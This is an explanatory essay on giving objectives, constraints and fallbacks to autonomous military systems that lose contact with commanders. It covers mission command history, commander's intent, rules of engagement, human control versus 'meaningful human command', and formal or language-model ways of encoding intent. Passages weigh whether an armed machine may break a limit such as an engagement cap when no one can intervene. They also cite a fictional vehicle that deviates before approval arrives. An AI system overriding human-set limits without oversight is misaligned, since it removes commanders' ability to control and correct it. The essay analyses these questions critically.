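# Setting objectives and constraints for autonomous military systems that act on local information

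## How commanders direct subordinates they cannot supervise

An autonomous military system is a machine, such as an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle, that carries out a task without a person steering it. People give it orders before it sets off, and it then acts on what its own sensors detect. It often has no working link to the people who sent it, because it is out of radio range or an enemy is jamming the signal. The commander therefore has to decide in advance what the machine should achieve, what it must avoid, and what should happen in a situation nobody planned for. Military professionals and scholars disagree on how to do this. Some would give the machine a purpose and some latitude in pursuing it, others would allow it only explicit tasks within fixed limits, and still others would let it use force only where a person controls each use.

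Commanders faced most of this problem before autonomous systems existed. A commander knows what an order is for, but the subordinate who carries it out hours or days later will know the actual situation. Captain Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer at the U.S. Army's infantry school in the 1930s, explained in a passage reprinted in Small Wars Journal that German orders left the method to the commander on the ground because only he could judge the conditions there. Armies therefore tell subordinates the purpose and trust them with the method, but also specify in advance what no subordinate may do on personal judgement.

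### From Prussia to current doctrine

Mission command is the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. It descends from the German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, from the words for "task" and "tactics". The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to reforms made after Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the manual gives the year as 1809). In the Army's account, reformers from Gerhard von Scharnhorst to Helmuth von Moltke saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and the Prussians spent decades arguing over how much to let those commanders decide.

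The military historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, puts the beginning half a century later. He credits Scharnhorst's reforms with giving later officers an intellectual starting point, but dates the practice itself from 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganising the army. A cabinet order that December told generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors", since officers whose seniors keep stepping in never learn to act alone. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander and former pupil of Roon's, took up the order enthusiastically. He recorded a general rebuking a staff officer who had calmly carried out an instruction. The general told the officer that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey.

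Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, supplied much of the reasoning. He held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that every large engagement creates a new situation that calls for new measures. He wanted orders to contain only the principal objective and each formation's mission. He warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others and adds to his own tasks until he cannot do them all. In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, young officers often moved without waiting for orders, and more than once they corrected their seniors' mistakes. But some commanders suppressed initiative, while others wanted more of it than their subordinates showed. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, Lieutenant-General August von Goeben wrote that he kept telling his subordinate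 generals to act independently.

It also had serious opponents. Officers such as Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, whom historians call the normal-tacticians, feared that an infantry attack would lose coordination if every subordinate chose his own way of making it. They wanted standard formations and firm control of fire, drilled identically throughout the army, with a little room for judgement inside them. The army rejected their view in its field manual of 1888 and again in the drill regulations of 1906, after German officers had studied the Boer and Russo-Japanese wars. Their concern about coordination is still relevant, and it would hold even if every subordinate were brilliant.

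Between the world wars, some officers asked how much independence units still needed if headquarters could talk to them by radio all the time. Marco Sigg, a historian whose findings Stahel summarises, examined three German divisions of the Second World War and found little *Auftragstaktik* at the lower levels. Better communications and the habit of leading from the front let senior commanders direct their subordinates closely. A German training document of 1944 put the proportions at 95 per cent adherence to the order and 5 per cent deviation. Sigg's divisions fought mainly defensive battles on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so the finding may not hold for the offensives of 1940. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the lesson that many Western armies drew after the war. According to *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy*, a paper in the U.S. military's research archive, they studied the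 German successes, concluded that mission command had been central to them, and wrote it into their own doctrine.

Mission command is now standard among the Western allies. *AJP-01*, NATO's highest-level doctrine publication, lists it among the tenets of joint operations, and the UK Ministry of Defence's short guide, *Doctrine bitesize AJP-01*, says it depends on trust and mutual understanding. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) summarises it as centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. The Air Force concedes that it centralised in practice over recent decades, and says it needs to change because communications may be jammed or broken. Australia adopted mission command in the 1990s through American and British advocates, but a paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that it did not adopt all of it. According to the paper, German soldiers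 may question or set aside an order that no longer fits the situation, but Australian military law gives no such leeway, so few Australians practise the original method.

Armies may not always follow the doctrine in practice. Before the 2019 manual appeared, General Stephen Townsend, the head of the U.S. Army's training command, acknowledged that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. Army War College students whose work is described in War Room partly blame peacetime bureaucracy. Officers who need permission for everything in barracks get little practice in acting without it.

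### What an order built on intent contains

The central part of such an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose, broad method and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army suggests three components. The purpose explains how the operation serves the wider plan of the headquarters above. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as hold certain ground or have a certain effect on the enemy. The commander gives a reason for each, so that subordinates who have to improvise can tell which tasks still matter. The end state describes the condition that the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population should be in when the operation ends. All this should fit into a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember without the written order. Field Marshal William Slim,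 who commanded British forces in Burma, drafted only this part of his operation orders himself and left the rest to his staff.

The intent is also a limit, which the name rather hides. A subordinate may improvise as far as the intent reaches and no further.

A U.S. Army order includes the commander's intent within five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and support), and command and signal (who commands and how people communicate). For each task, the commander specifies who is to do what, when, where and, most importantly, why. The commander also provides resources (forces, materiel, information and time) and states the constraints. The U.S. Air Force adds that the order should specify which decisions the subordinate may make, and whether that authority is permanent, temporary or dependent on stated conditions.

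An order from the 1991 Gulf War shows how purpose, tasks, resources and limits fit together. Turkey had not yet agreed to let American aircraft fly combat missions from Incirlik air base, so the planners of the air campaign could not include the wing there in their detailed schedule. Instead, they told its commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, to open a second front in the north whenever it became possible. To serve that purpose, he was to deny the Iraqi air force a refuge by attacking its northern bases, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in northern Iraq. He had enough strike, escort, reconnaissance and refuelling aircraft to mount raids without outside help. He was limited to an area of responsibility in northern Iraq, which suited the wing because some of its aircraft lacked the range to reach south of Baghdad. The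 higher headquarters kept authority over his plans and the right to assign him particular missions, which it occasionally did. Downer decided the rest, and the wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day.

A commander's intent can be very short if the recipient already knows a great deal. On 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb had seven special operations helicopters on the American east coast, and his entire guidance for the next week was "go help Americans". His crews flew rescue and medical teams to the attack sites in New York and at the Pentagon. Three words were enough because the crews already knew what their helicopters could do, whom to coordinate with, what help would look like and which risks were worth taking. The U.S. Air Force concludes that greater competence and trust allow a more concise intent. It adds that such orders work best when the assumptions behind the intent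 are likely to stay true during the mission, a condition that matters whenever contact may fail.

Writing a good commander's intent is hard even for people who believe in the practice. In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Captain Bill Shafley describes preparing a U.S. Navy destroyer squadron for deployment. His staff worked hard on the format of its orders, which had sections on purpose, method, critical information and acceptable risk, but after each order he still had to explain to his ship captains in plain language what he wanted. He lost sleep to phone calls reporting information that his orders had asked for but that proved irrelevant. His model is Admiral Chester Nimitz's letter on calculated risk before the Battle of Midway in 1942, which told two admirals in five sentences when to commit their ships. Shafley summarises the letter as avoiding attack unless you know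 you can win.

Commanders can check whether a subordinate has understood their intent by asking for a plan. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman what he wanted done to the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, but declined to set a plan of campaign and asked Sherman to submit one. Sherman replied six days later with his planned operations and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies, a point Grant had only implied. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman understood the purpose as well as the task.

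### The half of doctrine that restricts

Armies supplement intent with rules of engagement, which are directives from a higher authority that set out when, where, how and against whom subordinates may use force. These rules may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never more permissive. For instance, a government that fears escalation may forbid its pilots to fire across a border, even at an aircraft they could lawfully attack.

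Control measures regulate where and when units act, so that they do not get in each other's way or shoot at each other. The U.S. Army considers the boundary the most important of these measures. A boundary is a line around the area for which a commander is responsible, and the commander has full freedom of action inside it except where the order limits it. The boundary confines a unit to its own area but lets it move there without asking its neighbours. The equivalent in the air is often a restricted operating zone, a block of airspace reserved for one user for a stated period.

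Air defence units also work under a weapons control order, which commanders change as the threat changes. Under "weapons hold" crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. When commanders change the order from tight to free, it no longer stops crews from firing at aircraft they cannot identify.

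All these devices involve a choice between controlling each action as it happens and controlling by rules agreed beforehand. NATO's *AJP-3.3.5*, the alliance's doctrine for airspace control, calls these positive control and procedural control. Positive control requires controllers to track each aircraft, identify it accurately and communicate with it. Procedural control relies on published instructions and on volumes of airspace reserved for stated times, so that aircraft stay apart even if nobody is watching. NATO rates positive control as safer, but it needs many more people and much more equipment, and an enemy can attack the radars and data links it depends on. Every scheme of positive control must therefore include a way to fall back on procedural control, with standing procedures already in place.

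Rules agreed beforehand are often numerical. In a sample table of airspace risks, NATO lets artillery shells pass no closer than one kilometre to a crewed helicopter and two kilometres to a crewed fixed-wing aircraft. It allows these distances only when troops on the ground are under attack and the ground commander approves. For uncrewed aircraft the minimum is one kilometre, or less for small ones. No risk to civil aviation is ever acceptable. The joint force commander decides how much risk is acceptable, and everyone else can apply the decision without asking again.

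The two halves combine differently between and within operations. In an air assault, the U.S. Army wants tight control over the landing phase, where helicopters and supporting fire have to arrive in an exact sequence, and much looser control over what the infantry does on the ground. Commanders leave more to subordinates in a pursuit than in a river crossing. The U.S. Air Force almost entirely excludes nuclear operations and certain offensive operations in cyberspace and in space from mission command, because uniformity matters more than initiative in those missions. It also allows commanders to make decisions themselves when subordinates lack the knowledge or awareness to do so.

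### What makes delegation to people work

Delegation first requires competent subordinates. A commander who delegates takes a risk on their judgement, based on how they have performed in training and on earlier operations. Years of common schooling give both sides a shared vocabulary and similar expectations of how things go, so orders can leave out whatever a trained officer would do anyway. Trust must also be mutual, because subordinates use their initiative only if they expect their commander to support them after honest mistakes. The U.S. Army therefore wants commanders to allow such mistakes in exercises, where they do less harm.

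The most demanding element is a duty to depart from the plan. Under U.S. Army doctrine, a subordinate must act on initiative once orders no longer suit the situation, whether because the enemy has done something unforeseen, a more serious threat has appeared or a better opportunity has opened up. The subordinate weighs the gain from acting against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and considers whether the action would further the higher commander's intent. If there is time, the subordinate tries to reach the commander with a proposal. If there is no contact, or the opportunity will not last, the subordinate must act anyway and report later. When it is unclear whether to ask or act, the doctrine favours acting, provided that the action stays within the intent.

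The Army illustrates this with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones, and the detailed plan became useless within minutes. But the men knew they were there to create a buffer between the enemy and the troops landing on the beaches. Small groups cut telephone lines, blocked roads and attacked any enemy positions they found. They caused so much confusion that some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

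Delegation depends on accountability. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do with the authority they are given, and the subordinates answer to them in turn. The U.S. Air Force warns that if superiors hold commanders accountable for events reasonably beyond their control, those commanders will protect themselves by taking back decisions they had delegated.

Delegation has failed through too much independence as well as too little. During the German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940, officers who found their assigned routes too confining ignored the movement plan, and the columns jammed on the few roads. By the second morning their commander, General Ewald von Kleist, was blaming independent decisions by junior leaders and threatening offenders with death. General Heinz Guderian, who led one of his corps, repeatedly disobeyed orders meant to limit the risk to the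 whole operation. Guderian also got spectacular results, so the case is hard to read as a simple warning against independence. Stahel finds that senior generals also did as they preferred throughout the war. They justified it by a general instruction to destroy the enemy, which was so broad that it ruled out almost nothing.

Too much control causes different failures. In March 1994 French troops serving with the United Nations came under Serb artillery fire near Bihac in Bosnia. Two American A-10 attack aircraft arrived within minutes, but an air strike needed approval from the UN Secretary-General's special representative, who spent hours seeking a political solution first. Approval came around midnight, but the mission was cancelled because of bad weather, poor communications and trouble finding the targets again. During the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, planners in Nebraska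 sent B-52 bombers towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, forbade evasive manoeuvres on the bomb run, and disregarded what returning crews told them. The enemy shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers. The Air Force chose both cases to argue for delegation, so they show how excessive control can do harm, but not how often it does. Whether control was excessive at Bihac is also debatable, because the decision to bomb during a negotiation was partly political.

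### What changes with a machine

Unlike a human subordinate, a machine shares no training with its commander and does not care what the commander thinks of it. It cannot answer for what it does, so only the commander's share of accountability remains. It can depart from a plan only as far as people allowed, deliberately or by oversight, before deploying it. Whether the principles of mission command still apply despite these differences is disputed.

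A commander wants crewed aircraft to be able to cross an area safely in the evening. In the afternoon, the commander sends eight uncrewed aircraft over the area for 40 minutes to find the enemy's vehicle-mounted air-defence radars. These radars move, so their positions from the day before are of little use. The radio link to the uncrewed aircraft will probably fail soon after they arrive, but they can still exchange data with each other over short distances.

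The *commander* has authority over the mission, decides what to delegate and is accountable for it. The *operator* enters the orders into the system, activates it and, if there is a link, supervises it. *Activation* is the moment after which the system can act without further human input, which in the example is when the operator releases the eight aircraft towards the area. Once the link has failed, nobody can correct mistakes or omissions in the orders.

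*Local information* is what the system gets from its own sensors and from nearby systems after activation, and the commander may not have it. For example, one aircraft might detect a radar transmitting beside a road that was empty in the latest photographs. Nearby aircraft will receive the detection within seconds, but the commander may not learn of it until the aircraft land.

The *objective* is the result the system is told to achieve, here locating the mobile radars in the area. It is narrower than the commander's purpose, the safe passage of the crewed aircraft, and the operator's input may or may not include that purpose. A *constraint* is any condition the system must respect while pursuing the objective. One constraint in the example, to avoid revealing the route the crewed aircraft will take, requires judgement. A *bound* is a measurable constraint fixed before activation, such as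 the edge of the area or the 40-minute limit.

A *fallback* is what the system does when it cannot continue within its orders: stop, return, hold or request instructions. NATO doctrine already provides something similar for uncrewed aircraft that lose their data link. The aircraft flies a programmed profile, which may have it circle while it tries to regain contact, divert to another airfield or return home. In the example, the commander expects the link to fail, so its loss alone does not trigger the fallback. Running short of fuel does, and so does losing track of position, because the aircraft then cannot check whether it is still inside the area.

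In the unarmed version, the aircraft only search and record. If they misidentify an object, they mark the map incorrectly, but an analyst can check the mark against other intelligence before anyone acts on it. In the armed version, the aircraft carry weapons and may use them. This makes the group an *autonomous weapon system*, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An *engagement* is one use of force by such a system against a target. A *target profile* is the generalised sensor pattern, such as a radar signature or a shape, that triggers an engagement. When the link is down, the operator cannot approve or cancel an engagement.

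| | Unarmed version | Armed version |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's purpose | Crewed aircraft can cross the area safely in the evening | The same |
| Objective | Locate mobile radars and record their positions | Locate mobile radars and put them out of action |
| Bounds | The stated area; 40 minutes | The stated area; 40 minutes; only targets that match the target profile; at most four engagements by the whole group |
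| Constraints that call for judgement | Avoid giving away the route of the crewed aircraft | The same, and avoid harm to civilians |
| Fallback | Return to base and report after landing | Stop engaging, return to base with any unused weapons and report after landing |

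## The case for commanding machines by intent

Some officers and researchers want commanders to direct autonomous systems much as they direct people, by stating the purpose and the limits and leaving the method to the machine. They argue that when the communications link fails, a machine that needs permission to depart from its orders cannot get it, even as new local information makes the plan out of date. In the radar example, the radars have moved by the time the eight aircraft reach the area, and only the aircraft can find out where. If their orders only list sectors to search, they will keep searching empty ones until the 40 minutes run out. Including the reason for the search gives the aircraft some basis for working out which radars threaten the evening crossing and which sectors can wait.

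Speed is another reason to command machines by intent. Michael (2020), then a U.S. Air Force major, argues in the monograph *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that drone swarms and hypersonic weapons may leave people too little time to approve each action.

The policy group ARI, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail, but warns that current AI is most dangerous in those conditions. Machine-learning models can fail without warning in situations unlike their training data. Operators are also most inclined to defer to the machine at such times, and nobody can step in. Losing contact does not by itself justify latitude, because a machine can also stop or fly home without a link. Latitude has to produce better results than such a fallback would, and that depends largely on the consequences of stopping.

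### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop the view in detail in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want to replace meaningful human control, the idea that people must understand and influence a weapon enough that its use of force remains their own decision. That idea has no agreed definition, but they draw on earlier reviews to identify four recurring elements: operators with enough training and information to decide well, a means of intervening in time, a system that testing has shown to be predictable, and accountability from design to retirement. They then define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene.

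Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision defeats the point of autonomy, because a machine that must wait for a supervisor loses the speed that made it worth acquiring. Supervision also needs a constant link, which the enemy can attack. Militaries normally assign responsibility through command, in which a superior delegates authority and still answers for the result, without watching every act. Hepworth and colleagues therefore doubt that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, since people make the whole chain of decisions that ends in deployment.

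Most of this criticism concerns intervention during the mission. Hepworth and colleagues keep training, testing and accountability in their proposal, so they disagree with supporters of human control less than the change of name suggests. They also call the worry about fully autonomous weapons largely theoretical, because it would be hard to name one in successful service. But Michael counts the Israeli Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon. This munition can circle for over an hour looking for air defences to attack, and nobody controls it after launch.

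Under meaningful human command, the commander delegates authority to the machine through a statement of intent, and the machine acts on its own within that intent. It may divide its mission into parts and pass them to other machines. Designers and commanders give it constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and doctrinal considerations a commander would weigh, rather than trying to predict everything it will do. The term comes from S. K. Devitt, who used it in 2023 for a scheme of directives written in advance, whereas Hepworth and colleagues tie it to mission command. They also base accountability more on the whole unit's controls and norms than on one operator's ability to override the machine. This fits the way armies work, but could make it harder to establish who is accountable for a particular bad decision.

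### A casualty evacuation

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional mission. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier nearby unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle already trained, evaluated and certified for such missions. In a spoken order, the commander explains the priorities, control measures and end state (the soldier in surgical care) but does not dictate a route.

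The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. Another runs off-road under trees, where the risk of detection is moderate and debris may block the way. The best-hidden route is steep and slow and could exhaust the vehicle's energy. The commander compares estimates of travel time, detection, energy use and mechanical failure, and picks the wooded route. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. It requires the vehicle to report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits, and to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle then repeats the mission, route and main constraints back to the commander, as a human subordinate would.

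On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so it carries on and sends a short message, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour that keeps the vehicle concealed would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour because the intent was to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander receives the request while the vehicle is on the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

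The story suits the case for latitude, because stopping in the woods could have killed the soldier. But it is invented, so its happy ending isn't evidence that a real vehicle would choose well. It also depends on an unresolved ambiguity in the order, which a sergeant could have asked about before setting off. The order was to *notify* the commander of a delay above 5 per cent, which sounds like a reporting threshold, but Hepworth and colleagues later describe the same figure as the limit of what the vehicle may do without approval.

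The difference would matter far more with weapons. Suppose the eight aircraft are armed, have made their four permitted engagements and then find a fifth radar. Attacking it would serve the purpose but break the limit. If the purpose can override a limit whenever the link is down, the limit stops working exactly when nobody can enforce it by other means. Under mission command, a human subordinate may already abandon the plan but not the rules of engagement. Orders to a machine would likewise have to specify whether each limit may be broken to serve the purpose.

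### Which principles carry over

Hepworth and colleagues also assess which principles of mission command a machine can meet. They revise the verdicts Bunker (2020) gave in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. Bunker held that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command, and argued that machines lack the emotions and moral sense that guide people in war. Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper for a Croatian military journal, explains the reasons behind each verdict. Bunker thought artificial intelligence could handle only simple environments that mathematics can define well. He expected human ingenuity to win on a complex battlefield, even though computers had beaten people at chess, Go and poker.

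| Principle | Verdict in 2020 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No. Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience. | No. The machine cannot trust the commander, though the commander can have confidence in the machine. |
| Shared understanding | Partly. A machine can share logical understanding but not moral understanding. | Yes. It can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the intent. |
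| Commander's intent | Partly. It works only for well-defined problems. | Yes. Intent supplies objectives and constraints that guide the machine's choices. |
| Mission orders | Partly, for the same reason. | Yes. Orders give a result and limits without dictating the method. |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly, for the same reason. | Yes, within bounds. The machine can combine known actions to get past an unforeseen obstacle. |
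| Risk acceptance | Yes. A machine can calculate possible outcomes. | Yes. It can quantify risks and compare them. |
| Competence | Yes. Performing a task well does not require emotion. | Left out of the comparison. |

Bunker's verdicts on intent, orders and initiative all depend on the premise that machines can handle only well-defined problems. That premise is weaker now that language models can take an order in ordinary speech and help turn it into a plan for a group of drones, so the upgrade for mission orders looks sound. The upgrade for intent is less secure, because Hepworth and colleagues treat intent mainly as a set of objectives and constraints to optimise. In doctrine, intent also explains why the objectives matter, so that a subordinate can tell when they no longer do. The fallen tree example shows that allowing initiative "within bounds" gives little guidance until somebody has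 decided which bounds can change.

The case for answering "yes" is weakest for shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers measure it only from the human side, with questionnaires about how well people understand the machine. The field has neither defined nor measured the machine's understanding. Bunker's doubt also concerned morality, which a working model of the mission does not address.

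A machine lacks the shared background that made "go help Americans" a sufficient order for the helicopter crews of 2001. A language model has broad general knowledge from text, but it lacks experience with the unit and its commander's habits. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders and machines to train together extensively, which should at least teach commanders what the machines tend to miss. Until then, designers or operators have to spell out much of what a commander could leave out of an order to a trained officer.

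Both sides say "yes" to risk acceptance, but only on a generous reading. Calculating a risk is different from accepting it. In the evacuation, the vehicle estimated the chances of detection and breakdown, and the commander decided which risk to take. The vehicle had nothing to lose and could not be held accountable for the outcome.

Michael reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bunker in the same month of 2020, calling the principles of mission command a wise approach to autonomous weapons. The two disagree less than they appear to, because Bunker asks whether a machine can have the qualities of a good subordinate, while Michael asks whether the principles help a commander decide how to use the machine. Michael treats intent and orders as the expression of how much risk the commander will accept, which sets the limits of the machine's initiative. A commander could use the principles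 in this way even if Bunker had found that machines can have none of the qualities of a good subordinate.

### What stands in for mutual trust

Both assessments agree that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust. This loss is limited, because fear of blame cannot stop a machine from using its initiative. The commander still needs good reason to rely on the machine. Hepworth and colleagues call this one-way trust and think it may be enough in a case like the evacuation, if the system is reliable and people continue to oversee it.

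Experience with unmanned systems seems to make soldiers more willing to use them. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. The soldiers considered unmanned aircraft riskier and less trustworthy than crewed ones, but those who had worked more with unmanned aircraft were more willing to use them. Familiarity can also produce too much confidence. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. The soldiers might mistake this for loyalty.

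In a 2019 article on The Forge, Mark McCallum argues that trust between soldiers already depends on institutions as well as personal bonds. Armed forces recruit people to a standard, train, qualify and retest them, and check that they follow procedures and that the procedures work. Senior officers can accept liability for events they did not witness because they trust this system. McCallum would extend it to machines, on the model of military aviation, which certifies aircraft and keeps testing aircrew. A system that learns only partly fits that model, because engineers govern the aircraft and operational commanders govern the crew, while a learning machine needs both kinds of oversight. He therefore proposes new authorities to approve training and testing data, qualifications for machines, and regular retests as the machines learn or their surroundings change.

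Michael notes that the less oversight a weapon will have, the more testing it needs beforehand. Testing only partly answers the trust objection, because it justifies confidence in conditions like those of the test, and machines are given latitude so that they can handle conditions nobody foresaw. McCallum himself doubts that people will rely on certified software when their own lives or legal liability are at stake.

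### Turning intent into something a machine can use

Before a machine can follow a commander's intent, someone has to express it in a form the machine can process. One approach uses an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them. Hepworth and colleagues recommend Onto4MAT, which Hepworth and Abbass published with a co-author in 2022. Mission command establishes who decides what, and with what accountability, while Onto4MAT is used to represent the decisions, roles, effects, constraints and justifications so that people and machines interpret them the same way.

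A command language can then use that vocabulary in sentences. *JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022) presents one for directing swarms, modelled on Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language with only three primary verbs: *come*, *go* and *do*. The paper demonstrates it on a simulated sheepdog herding sheep. Forces of attraction and repulsion move the simulated animals, so *come* stands for attraction, *go* for repulsion and *do* for staying put. A second verb specifies the action, such as collecting or driving. JSwarm has separate sentence forms for intent, behaviour and the current state. For example, `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1` expresses the intent that a dog should herd a flock.

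The commander in the radar example might write: "Locate the mobile radars so that crewed aircraft can cross safely this evening, and do not give away their route." On the pattern of the published examples, the unarmed version could become:

`Group1.Do.Locate.Radars`

`Aircraft3.Come((x = 12,y = 7).0.300).Searching(NULL.0.120).Sector4`

`Aircraft3.Do.Tracking(60).Radar2`

The top line is the intent. The middle line is a behaviour: within 300 seconds, aircraft 3 should reach a point on the map and spend 120 seconds searching sector 4. The bottom line is a state the aircraft reports, namely that it has been tracking a radar for a minute.

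This translation keeps the task but loses most of the reasoning behind it. An intent sentence has no place for a time, so "this evening" is dropped, and it has no place for a reason. The operator could add `CrewedAircraft.Do.Cross.Area`, but the grammar couldn't show that the search is meant to support the crossing. An ontology could record that link as a justification, though somebody would still have to specify how it should affect the aircraft's choices.

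The instruction about the route is harder still. The operator could write `Group1.Do.Conceal.Route`, but the aircraft would need a definition of concealment that covers what an enemy might infer from their search pattern. They would also need the route itself, which an enemy might recover from a crashed aircraft. The operator would probably replace the instruction with a rule, such as searching the whole area evenly. The aircraft could follow that rule exactly, but they would waste some of their 40 minutes on ground that does not matter.

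Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet deliberately restricted the language to statements with one exact meaning because they considered ambiguity too hard for the AI of 2022 to handle. This restriction lets people check that the machine's actions match what they told it. The researchers had not yet tried the language with human users.

Language models make it possible to start from the commander's own words. Ji, Hu and colleagues, in *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, combined a language model with a system that captures the operator's intention and turns it into commands for a drone swarm. It succeeded 94 per cent of the time, matching experts who controlled the drones by hand. Language models that produced the commands directly succeeded 11 per cent of the time, so the system around the model evidently accounts for much of the success. The work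 was on disaster rescue, and the results may not carry over to combat, where an enemy would try to mislead the drones.

Other researchers use formal rules to limit what the language model can propose. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, the mission's goals and rules take the form of temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at every moment or at some moment. Two of the rules in the radar example would look like this:

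G(searching → inside area) ∧ F(at base)

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", so an aircraft must be inside the area whenever it searches and must eventually be back at base. The language model suggests sequences of subtasks that fit the current scene and satisfy the rules, and the operator confirms only occasionally. The method expresses bounds very well, but it cannot express "do not give away the route" until somebody defines that phrase in terms the aircraft can check.

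In *Human Informed Adaptive Swarm Mission Planning*, a language model converts a supervisor's advice into constraints, and the system then replans for only some of the robots. In simulated missions with hidden danger zones, this helped the robots meet deadlines and stay safe. However, the supervisor has to be in contact to give advice, so the method stops helping once the link fails.

The U.S. military is now paying for this kind of translation. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, and two partners offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" (DIU, 2026), software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine action. The aim is to let people "work the way they already command", according to an official statement in Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*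 (2026). At least two of the selected entries included an open OpenAI model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the model was to translate spoken commands into digital instructions and have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026).

That division is imperfect, because a translator that misinterprets a limit changes what the swarm will do. A commander can catch such an error by having the system repeat the plan back before activation, as the evacuation vehicle did.

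Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme was still advancing in November, when the department described it as putting one operator in charge of a mixed fleet. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds with live tests, and the department will publish results only when the competition ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says a commander should be able to specify effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language. The list omits the purpose, so software built to it could make tasking much easier and still lack the part of the intent on which the case for latitude depends.

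### Where control should sit

Some officers object that mission command starts from a preference for delegation. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that a commander should first ask where control belongs in the situation at hand. Under their alternative, flexive command, the person who best understands the situation should make each decision, whether that person is at the front or in a distant headquarters, provided that the decision can arrive in time to matter.

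Four questions help determine the level at which a decision should be made: how fast the decision cycle is and whether the commander can influence it, how complex the problem is, how difficult communication is, and what failure would mean politically and strategically. Fast-changing situations, poor communications and large numbers of simultaneous operations favor deciding at a lower level, while strategic risk and hard, unfamiliar problems favor a higher one. The Apollo 13 astronauts, for instance, depended on engineers on the ground to devise an improvised air filter.

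Hill and Niemi also dispute the idea that history favours delegation. Their example is the Macedonian phalanx, which worked because its soldiers did not make independent decisions. They expect automation to leave junior officers with fewer decisions too. Once many machines coordinate at high speed, a junior officer nearby can neither keep up nor intervene without disrupting them, so the human decisions that still matter will move to higher levels. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) fear that such technology will encourage senior leaders to bypass their staffs and junior commanders, and may end mission command. If so, a commander might give machines more latitude and human subordinates less.

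In the radar example, the answers to the four questions differ from one decision to another. Choosing the next sector to search is quick, local and of little political consequence, so the aircraft should do it. Striking a radar near a neutral border could widen the war, so the commander should decide whether to do it. Hill and Niemi distinguish awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from understanding, which is knowing why and what to do about it. While the link works, the aircraft can send what they detect to someone who understands it. Once the link fails, the commander can't decide on a strike near the border when the need arises, so the commander must decide before activation, either by setting a bound that keeps engagements away from the border or by sending the aircraft unarmed.

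## The case for explicit tasks inside fixed bounds

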